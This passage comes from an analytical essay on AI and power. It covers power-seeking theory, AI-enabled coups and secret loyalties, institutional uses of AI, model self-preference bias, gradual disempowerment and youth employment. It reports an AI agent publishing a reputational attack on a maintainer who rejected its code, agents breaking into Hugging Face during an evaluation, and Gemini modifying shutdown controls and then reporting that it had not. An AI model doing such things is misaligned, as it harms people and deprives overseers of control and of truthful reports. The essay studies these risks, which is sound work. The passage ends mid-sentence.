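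Even that result could have an innocent explanation. The effect of goal conflict was largest in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, particularly in a scenario where a user asks for an email opposing an urgent purchase. The models often failed to send it because they asked the user for clarification first. They also remarked most often that they might be in a test, so their behaviour in real use could differ.

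### Two cases outside the laboratory

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had closed the agent's request to add a minor performance improvement because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent responded with a link to the post (Willison, 2026). It had researched his past work and accused him of acting out of ego and fear of competition. It later posted an apology but continued to submit code to other projects.

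The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later, in a statement that Shambaugh published on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. The operator had supervised the agent mostly through messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that the post had been badly received, the operator told it to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* adds that the operator apologised to Shambaugh only in case the experiment had harmed him, and never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

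The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. It contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval at 75%, the chance that the operator directed or approved it at 20%, and the chance that a human was posing as an AI at 5%. The agent's 59 hours of continuous activity fit the first explanation, but nobody can verify the operator's account, and there are no logs beyond the agent's public activity.

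The attack was direct under all of these explanations, which differ only in who held the power. According to The Decoder, about a quarter of those who commented on the affair sided with the agent, so Shambaugh lost some control over what strangers thought of him. Unlike the blackmailing models of 2025, the agent made no threat beforehand, so the case is evidence about reputational attacks but doesn't confirm the blackmail results.

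The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that July.

### Turner's POWER: a measure of options

Many researchers expect such incidents to become more serious because they think capable agents will seek power whatever their goals. The best-known formal version of this idea is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between states of a simple world and receives a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. They define the agent's POWER in state s as

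POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward in the present state, and V\* is the largest total of discounted rewards that the agent could collect starting there. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. E is an average over many possible reward functions, or goals the agent might have. The fraction in front converts a total over time into an average per step.

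Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down can only stay where it is. If that state's reward is r, the agent's discounted future rewards add up to γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. The average of r is 1/2, so the POWER of the shutdown state is 1/2.

If the agent is in a room with two states and can stay in either or move between them, it can settle in the better one whatever the rewards turn out to be. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so POWER rises to 2/3. With three such states, it would be 3/4.

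The agent is alone in this example, and its POWER rose because it could reach another state, not because anyone lost anything. An agent can also take away someone's freedom without gaining POWER. If the agent locked a guard in a cupboard, and this neither opened nor closed any state to the agent, its POWER would stay at 2/3 even though the guard had lost almost all freedom of action. POWER therefore measures the options open to an agent, while power in Barnett and Duvall's sense requires a social relation and an effect on someone's ability to determine their own circumstances.

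Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the same point about a similar definition, using the example of friends ordering a pizza. Each friend is so deferential that the others would accept any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings, but not at the others' expense. When people want different things and won't defer, one person has the power to get an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. A search for options becomes a search for control over people only under those conditions.

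### Will AI agents seek power?

Turner and colleagues proved that if one state offers a copy of all the options another offers, plus others, it has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if you swap any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the state with more options as favour the other. Since shutdown leaves a single option, avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions in this sense. The theorem concerns perfectly optimal agents, and Turner and colleagues left extending it to trained systems for later work.

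In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means are useful for so many ends that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a means can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

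Thorstad doubts that the theorem can show this. Avoiding shutdown explains why a dangerous agent would be hard to stop, but not why it would be dangerous. Having more options is also compatible with wanting to benefit humanity. Dmitri Gallow, whom Thorstad cites, adds that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. By the theorem's way of counting, most goals would then favour Dreamland. If agents would really go there, the danger has an easy remedy. But if they would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

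His most damaging objection to the swapping of rewards is that a count of possible goals cannot replace evidence about the goals that training produces. Suppose a decent person could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favour one of the crimes. This is little evidence about how likely the person is to commit one, because upbringing doesn't produce values at random, and training doesn't produce goals at random either.

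Tarsney, replying to earlier versions of Thorstad's and Gallow's arguments, defends part of the thesis. He models agents that have randomly generated goals and choose whatever best serves them. Such an agent is more likely to take one path over another if it offers all the same options and more, because the extra options can't hurt and might help. If the path widens the agent's choices in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it, and will accept some risk to do so. Under mild assumptions, this reasoning applies to surviving and gathering information.

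But real choices usually open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can then predict what an agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two paths. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest prefers the first path, because it can then avoid that outcome with certainty instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. No single ranking of the paths by power predicts both choices. The thesis predicts more when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, because that would help with almost any goal.

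Tarsney's results answer the complaint that nobody had shown in general terms that power is useful, but not the objection about swapped rewards. Tarsney acknowledges this, and gives no argument that the goals of real AI agents resemble random ones. But Thorstad's own reassurance is weak. He reports that GPT-4o refused, for sound moral reasons, when asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, but what a model says in conversation is limited evidence of what it does when given a task. In one run of *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3.1 Pro modified a system's shutdown controls and then reported that it had avoided bypassing them.

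The propensity tests give direct but mixed evidence on this dispute. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compared two variants in which the rules permitted the shortcut, and found that agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless for the task. Usefulness had some influence, as the thesis predicts. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it made little difference whether misconduct would achieve its result, which they take as some evidence that models respond more to the salient parts of a story than to consequences. They add that their cues about success were often subtle, and that they could not tell whether the models noticed them.

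## Control through institutions and the evidence for it

The tests of direct control check for misconduct by an AI system, but institutional power can grow even when a system does exactly what its users asked. In the invented benefits agency, the assistant ranked cases by a target that managers had set, and claimants still lost their appeals. AI can give someone this kind of power in four main ways: by drafting rules that later bind others, by choosing which matters reach decision-makers, by screening people or proposals, and by making customers dependent on a supplier that is hard to leave.

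The office that uses an AI system or the company that developed it usually holds the institutional power. The system itself can plausibly hold that power only where its tendencies determine what happens to people and nobody in either organisation chose those tendencies.

### Drafting rules

When an official uses a language model to write a rule, the official describes the aim and the model returns a full text. That text has to settle whatever the request left open, such as definitions, exemptions, deadlines and who must prove what. The official edits the draft but may overlook a choice that nobody knew had to be made. Once the agency adopts it, the rule binds people who had no contact with the drafter, and it still binds them after the official has left.

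The US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model, according to department records and six staff members interviewed for ProPublica's *Transportation Department Plans to Use AI to Write Regulations* (2026). The department's general counsel wanted a rule to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and told staff that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce the text. Ascher's critical article *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026) noted that officials apparently expected AI to do 80 to 90% of the work. One staff member told ProPublica that a presenter had dismissed most of the text in the preambles of these documents as "word salad" that Gemini could write. An American agency uses the preamble to give its reasons for a rule and answer objections from the public,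 and courts read it when somebody challenges the rule.

The department's leaders hold the power here, because they chose the tool and approve the result. Google would hold some of it if Gemini's tendencies shaped the final rules unnoticed, for example a tendency to let manufacturers certify their own products where an expert would have required inspections. Checking for this would mean comparing Gemini's drafts with the published rules, and outsiders don't know which rules to check. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, describes the problem in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). According to the abstract, agencies already use AI to write regulations but don't acknowledge it in specific cases, and AI-written text can pass undetected, so someone who wants to sue over improper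 use lacks the information to do so. Dooling also accepts that AI and other outside helpers can legitimately assist rule-writers. The abstract is good evidence that agencies use AI to draft rules, but it doesn't show that this has changed what any rule requires.

### Choosing what decision-makers see

Suppose an agency receives 40,000 public comments on a draft rule, and a language model condenses them into three pages for the official in charge. Twelve small bus operators have pointed out that the rule would make their routes illegal. If the summary omits their objection, the official hasn't rejected it, so the operators have no decision to appeal. The agency holds the power if it decided what the summary should cover, but the developer holds part of it if the agency accepted the product's default settings.

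*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how much an AI system can change what decision-makers consider. It describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large conference on artificial intelligence, in which each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation, but the senior committee members who chose which papers advanced to the second round could read them.

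Of the reviewers and senior members who answered a survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Far fewer, 13.8%, said that it had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6% said that it had not.

However, people may not notice what has steered their attention, and the respondents were volunteers. The conference also kept its human reviewers, so a point that the AI missed could still reach the committee. The official with the three-page summary has no second source unless somebody reads the comments.

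### Screening and the taste for model-written text

An employer with more applicants than it can interview can use a language model to compare applications and produce a shortlist. The employer holds the power because it chooses this method and can change it. A human may never read the rejected applications. The model may also have preferences that the employer never asked for, and researchers have closely studied one of these, a preference for text written by language models.

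In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The models had to recommend one item from each pair, and they saw every pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. Human judges did the same task without knowing who had written what. The table gives the share of choices that went to the model-written description.

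| Item | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-4's text, chosen by humans | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products and smaller for papers. For films, it disappears when GPT-3.5 wrote the text. The study's human figures are weak because they come from only 13 research assistants, with six for each type of item. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the gaps may be different for current models.

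Critics suggested that the models might write more effective descriptions. In their *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues answered that they count as bias only the extent to which models prefer model-written text more than humans do. They agreed that larger and more varied groups of human judges are needed, but argued that if model-written text is effective only with other models, people who write for themselves still lose. Laurito and colleagues call the price of access to a good model a "gate tax" on anyone who wants fair treatment.

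Who benefits depends on whether each model prefers its own text or all of them prefer model-written text in general. If models preferred their own, a company whose model screened applications would give its paying customers an advantage. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this with the same data. Five models had written the descriptions and chosen between them, so the paper could compare how often a model's text won when that model judged it with how often it won when the other four did. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a true difference of five points. The models therefore share a strong preference for model-written text, and any extra preference for their own is small.

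In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had language models rewrite the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were widespread. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After statistical controls for text quality, the larger models showed a "self-preference bias" of 67 to 82%. This is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the other, so 82% means that it chose its own about 91 times in 100. Three of the models also picked their own summaries in cases where human annotators had judged the human version better.

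In these pairs, however, the model's own summary was the only machine-written one, so a preference for machine-written text in general would give the same result. When Xu and colleagues compared models with each other, DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own summaries to those of Llama 3.3, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. This fits Żatuchin's account better than a general tendency of models to prefer their own summaries.

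Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The effect would probably be smaller in real hiring, because the models in the experiment read only the résumé summaries, not the work history. Two simple remedies reduced the bias by 17 to 63%: telling the model to ignore where a text came from, and combining its vote with those of smaller models.

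No one at the employer or the developer seems to have chosen this preference, so this is the closest case to the AI system being the holder. The employer can still test for the bias and correct it, and if the employer knows about the bias and keeps the screening unchanged, the employer is clearly the holder.

### Peer review and the grading of AI systems

Peer review is a second kind of screening, and reviewers have adopted AI whether or not conferences planned for it. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that a detector classed about 21% of reviews for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, as fully AI-generated, but warns that such detectors are imperfect. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews behind its decisions that year, so 21% would be about 16,000.

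In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences. They found that AI-assisted reviews did not favour AI-assisted papers once they took the quality of the papers into account. Before that adjustment, reviewers at ICLR who used AI gave human-written papers 0.25 points more than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points more. The gap arose because AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

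*LLM-REVal* (2025) gives some evidence the other way. AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher, but when human checkers looked at the 15 pairs with the widest score gaps, they preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. These extreme cases are weak evidence about ordinary papers. Also, most of the data in the study by Sharma and colleagues came from people who used AI as an aid, not from AI reviewers working alone. When Sharma and colleagues generated reviews entirely with AI, the scores bunched together and failed to separate good papers from bad.

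AI reviewers are also generous and sensitive to wording. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. The figure for a GPT model was 16 of 50, so the result depends heavily on the model. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that changing a paper's language can alter the outcome of an AI review even when the research content stays the same. If a conference relies on such reviews to choose papers, authors who know which wording works gain an advantage.

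People still make the final decisions at these conferences. Sharma and colleagues found that, given the same reviewers' scores, committee members who used AI to write their summaries accepted papers more often than those who did not, while summaries generated entirely by AI were harsher. They conclude that the committee members weren't simply letting the model decide.

Developers and researchers also use language models to grade other AI systems. Azarm and colleagues, for example, used one to flag misconduct in their transcripts. Whoever selects the grader and sets the pass mark holds the power, and those affected include buyers and regulators who rely on the result. A grader's biases could cause one system to pass and another to fail. Żatuchin's survey of this research describes models' preference for their own answers as real but small and mostly a matter of style. Chen and colleagues,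 for instance, reduced it by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in the same style. An AI agent under review may also try to influence its reviewer, but that is direct control rather than control through an institution.

### Dependence on a supplier

A ministry that adopts an AI system trains its staff on it, connects it to the ministry's files and tests it for sensitive work. Each step makes switching to a rival product more expensive. If switching would cost the ministry $5 million in retraining, testing and lost time, the developer can raise prices or change how the model behaves, and staying remains cheaper as long as the change costs the ministry less than $5 million. The developer therefore holds power over the ministry even if it never makes a threat.

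States also have power over suppliers. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, adapt Barnett and Duvall's definition of power to relations between governments and AI companies. They argue that a company can deter regulation by threatening to relocate, and can make oversight harder by keeping model details secret. A government can restrict the company's access to chips or electricity, ban its exports or require outside safety tests. Governments also strengthen these companies with subsidies, and the companies strengthen governments by supplying surveillance and military technology.

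The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, involved both kinds of hold. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, traces the dispute to Anthropic's request that the government agree not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

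The government's concern is reasonable in principle. A military that plans around a model depends on how the model behaves, and the developer knows more about that behaviour than the military and can change it in later versions. If the developer objects to an operation, the model may no longer do what the military relied on it to do.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the designation was the right response. Anthropic stated its conditions openly, so the Pentagon could refuse them and buy elsewhere, which it could not do if a supplier had hidden its influence. Every developer can influence the models it trains, so that ability alone doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. In August 2026, a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The two courts applied different laws, so their decisions don't settle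 which side was right about the underlying dispute.

The case needs two entries when classified by type of power. Anthropic holds institutional power because the Pentagon depends on it as a supplier. The designation is an exercise of compulsory power by the government, since it acts directly on one named company.

### How a small group could prepare a coup

A developer's influence over its models would matter far more if those models ran an army. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize a state, including an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors.

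- **Replaceable personnel.** Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal to that leader alone would no longer need their cooperation.
- **Secret loyalties.** The head of an AI company could have systems built that appear to obey the law but secretly serve that person. Those systems could then help to design the next generation and pass the loyalty on, until compromised systems reached the military.
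- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or break into military computers.

The third factor makes the others worse, because a group with better AI than its overseers could hide a secret loyalty from them. Forethought adds that controlling a small part of the armed forces might be enough for a coup, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

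One of its scenarios shows how little anyone would have to do openly. During a crisis, a military buys robots to replace soldiers and is under pressure to deploy them quickly. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders.

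Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three factors depended on AI far more capable than existed at the time. The first two also require governments and armies to put such systems in important positions. Forethought expects public scrutiny to push developers towards systems that follow the law, but doubts that this will be enough, because leaders have an interest in loyal systems and the authority to ask for them. The evidence for secret loyalties consists of experiments in which researchers trained models to hide a goal until the models could act on it. These experiments show that a developer could build such a system, but not that the developer could get it past a military's checks.

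A completed coup is compulsory power. The new rulers control officials and citizens directly, by arrest or by force, and dominate the state's institutions so completely that these become their instruments. The preparation is mostly institutional, consisting of decisions about which systems the army buys, whose orders they follow and who has access to them. Other people still carry out these decisions and could reverse them, but each decision leaves legislators, judges and officers fewer ways to stop an unlawful order later. The case would therefore count as institutional power at first, and also as compulsory power once nobody outside the group planning the coup can change whom the systems obey. Secret loyalties are an exception, because a developer that sells a compromised system deceives a particular buyer and so has compulsory power over that buyer from the start.

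Forethought's remedies address the institutional stage. It recommends that governments buy critical systems from several independent providers and make sure that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. It also recommends that developers audit their models for secret loyalties and write limits into their contracts with governments. This advice partly supports each side in the Pentagon dispute, where Anthropic wanted limits on use and the Pentagon worried about a developer's hold over its models. Either the supplier or the customer could misuse a military AI system, so guarding against only one leaves a state exposed to the other.

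### Does AI weaken institutions or help them?

Forethought is concerned that a few people will capture institutions. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) expect AI to damage institutions such as the rule of law, universities and the press even where nobody intends it. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" and argue that AI erodes expertise, cuts short decision-making, and isolates people from one another. Institutions adapt because their members learn from colleagues, disagree and answer for their decisions. If AI removes the opportunities to do this, institutions lose their ability to change and their claim to be trusted.

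Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replies that the claim lacks a baseline. Perlman argues, in an abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, when real ones often work badly. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, for example, the alternative to imperfect help from AI may be no help at all. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, thinks that trust in institutions and commitment to their rules were falling long before AI, and that AI speeds up the decline. But Horwitz considers Perlman's question about the baseline partly beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey write about the social life of institutions and not only their output.

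The AAAI trial is evidence that AI can help an institution under strain. The conference received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. The system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that reached full review, for under a dollar each. Biswas and colleagues report that survey respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse on the other three, which were dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

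The trial answers part of Hartzog and Silbey's argument by showing that AI doesn't have to cut a decision short if the organisers label its contribution, withhold its verdict and keep the human reviewers. It can't show what happens to expertise, because it covered one conference and a reviewer's skill would fade over years. The trial also still depended on a supplier, OpenAI, which donated the computing credits. At ICLR, many reviewers apparently let AI write the whole review, which is much closer to what Hartzog and Silbey fear.

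Government agencies may have less reason than a conference to use AI well. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) argues that AI could make agencies more capable without making them more effective. If their incentives stay the same, they may produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. Nick Caputo, whose more hopeful essay Broughel was answering, agrees that agencies need incentives to use AI in the right ways. One way to check for this problem at the Department of Transportation would be to compare the preambles Gemini drafts with officials' actual reasons for the rules.

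## Unequal positions and the evidence for them

If the Department of Transportation's lawyers let Gemini draft rules for ten years, new lawyers there may never learn to write them. They could still approve or reject a draft, but they would depend on the model for the skill lawyers were once hired for. The model would then have structural power over them, like the benefits assistant's power over caseworkers who could only approve its drafts.

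AI can change such a relation by supplying what the weaker side used to supply.

| Pair | What the weaker side supplies | What this lets it do | What it loses if AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and worker | Labour and know-how | Strike, quit, bargain over pay | Leverage over the owner, and the wage |
| Ruler and soldier | Force, and the willingness to use it | Refuse an order | The ability to stop an unlawful order |
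| Ruler and taxpayer | Revenue | Demand a say in return | The ruler's main reason to listen |
| Adviser and advised | Judgement about the advice | Overrule the adviser | The skill to tell good advice from bad |

### What workers, soldiers and taxpayers can refuse

Owners need workers to produce anything, and workers influence what firms produce by spending their wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts labour's share of American GDP at about 60%, where it has stayed for over a century, and consumer spending at about 70% of GDP. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, workers would lose both their leverage and most of the income they spend. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complex work that the machines couldn't do. They couldn't do that again if AI could do the more complex work too.

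Workers' position could weaken before AI replaces them, because firms and students have less reason to pay for training in a skill they expect AI to take over. Rising wages would not mean that workers are secure. In a simple model Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow while AI takes over the early tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

Rulers need people as well. Soldiers can refuse an order, as Forethought points out, and a government can't badly mistreat their families, because the army might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated forces would remove both limits, and nobody would have to plot a coup for this to happen. A parliament could openly approve every purchase to save soldiers' lives and still end up with an army that has no soldiers to refuse orders.

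For taxpayers, Kulveit and colleagues use the example of "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing most citizens, and citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. The same could happen in a state that lived on the profits of AI companies. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil, and Norwegians still pay high taxes. So the analogy suggests a danger mainly for states whose institutions are already weak, or that lose much more of their tax revenue than Norway has.

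In the extreme case, where owners employ nobody, AI would end the relation between owner and worker instead of making it more unequal, because owners would have no workers to hold structural power over. Former workers would probably take up a new position, such as recipient of public support, and whoever pays for that support would hold the corresponding position. Anyone classifying this threat should name the new pair of positions.

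### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues use these cases to argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system tries to seize control. They make six claims.

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them doing so: deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and the systems' need for human labour and thought.
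3. If the systems need people less, both of these weaken, and results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they fail together, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

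Much of the argument depends on how far a state looks after its people because it needs them, rather than because of votes or law. Pensioners are a counterexample. They supply little labour, yet in many democracies they keep their votes and receive a large share of public spending. But this doesn't settle what would happen in a society where hardly anyone works. Most pensioners have worked, and the people who now pay for them expect to grow old. A society with few workers would have no such paying majority.

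The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economic part of the argument. It argues that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. These owners could have AI systems invest on their behalf, and if AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the proposal to redistribute income and reply that it shifts the burden onto the state, which would no longer need its citizens' taxes but would control their income. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

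The two sides are closer than they appear, because the essay accepts that only a small fraction of people would own enough capital to benefit, and it predicts an extreme concentration of power among humans. A worker with no savings would lose almost as much either way. The two sides disagree about whether some people would remain in charge or AI-run systems would escape everyone's control.

The essay has the stronger argument on that question so far. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems do what they want and tell them the truth, those people would learn that they were about to lose power, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. The essay rates a loss of power by all humans, with AI systems that behave as intended, as about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't behave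 as intended. This figure is a guess, and the essay gives no calculation for it.

Kulveit and colleagues' answer is competition. A company that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure. This explains well why people would stop making day-to-day decisions, but less well why they would stop owning the proceeds, since an owner can let an AI system run a business unsupervised and still collect the profit. Ownership could become nominal, like the British monarch's power over taxes, which the government still collects in the monarch's name. But the monarchs lost their control partly through civil war and revolution, and they were aware of losing it.

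Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Institutions also differ between countries. The European Union might cushion job losses that the United States would not, which makes a "global and permanent" loss of power less likely.

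These are reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. The screenwriters won limits on AI because the studios still needed writers, and a union that waited until the studios no longer needed its members would have little to withhold. This also weakens the essay's suggestion that society can safely deal with the problem as it emerges. Voting doesn't rely on labour as directly, so its effectiveness as resistance depends largely on whether a state would honour votes that it could ignore without serious consequences.

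The essay also discusses whether handing decisions to AI would still be bad if the AI were wiser and kinder than the people it replaced. Such an AI might well make better decisions, but people who are well looked after can still lose the ability to determine their own circumstances. A sorter should record that loss of control and judge separately whether it was worth it.

### What has happened to young workers' jobs

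The main evidence that AI is already changing workers' position comes from American payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how far language models could do or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

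Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and they did not adjust through base pay. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI, but was flat or rising where people mainly use it as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. In a related comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Exposed occupations had also diverged from the rest during the pandemic, and the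 gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

Education could be a rival explanation, or it could be how AI has its effect, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. Two findings suggest that AI is at least part of the cause. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked, and a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree.

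Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that other studies have reached a range of results. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. That is early for an effect of ChatGPT, which was released at the end of that November. A general slowdown in hiring may also have contributed. In the ADP data, hiring rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure to AI. Such a slowdown could hit young people in exposed jobs hardest, because many of them start work only after a degree and depend on new hiring at these ages.

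The evidence on dismissals is also somewhat mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in jobs exposed to AI left or lost them no more often than before, but they cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap alone would not show that power had shifted. Power concerns what each side can make the other accept, and the same employment figures can occur whether or not that has changed. Suppose a firm hires 80 junior analysts instead of 100. If the other 20 find equally good work elsewhere and the 80 can still refuse unpaid overtime, the firm has gained no power over either group. If none of the 100 can find work elsewhere, the 80 may accept almost anything to keep their jobs, and the firm has gained a great deal of power over them.

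Stable base pay is evidence against a large shift in leverage toward employers, since employers with more leverage would probably use it. But this evidence is weak because pay adjusts slowly and the figures don't cover bonuses, hours or how managers treat people. A better test would be whether workers in exposed jobs quit less often, win fewer concessions or put up with worse conditions than similar workers elsewhere.

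The gap is also weak evidence of who holds the power. Managers decide how many people to hire, and the firm's owners keep the savings. An AI system doesn't hold power over a junior analyst just because it does the analyst's work, any more than a loom held power over a weaver. It could count as the holder only if its own tendencies, rather than anyone's decision, governed what workers could do.

### How reliance on an adviser can grow

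In the relation between adviser and advised, the AI system is a more plausible holder. Oberman models it with one main quantity, reliance, which is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. Each round it changes by the rule

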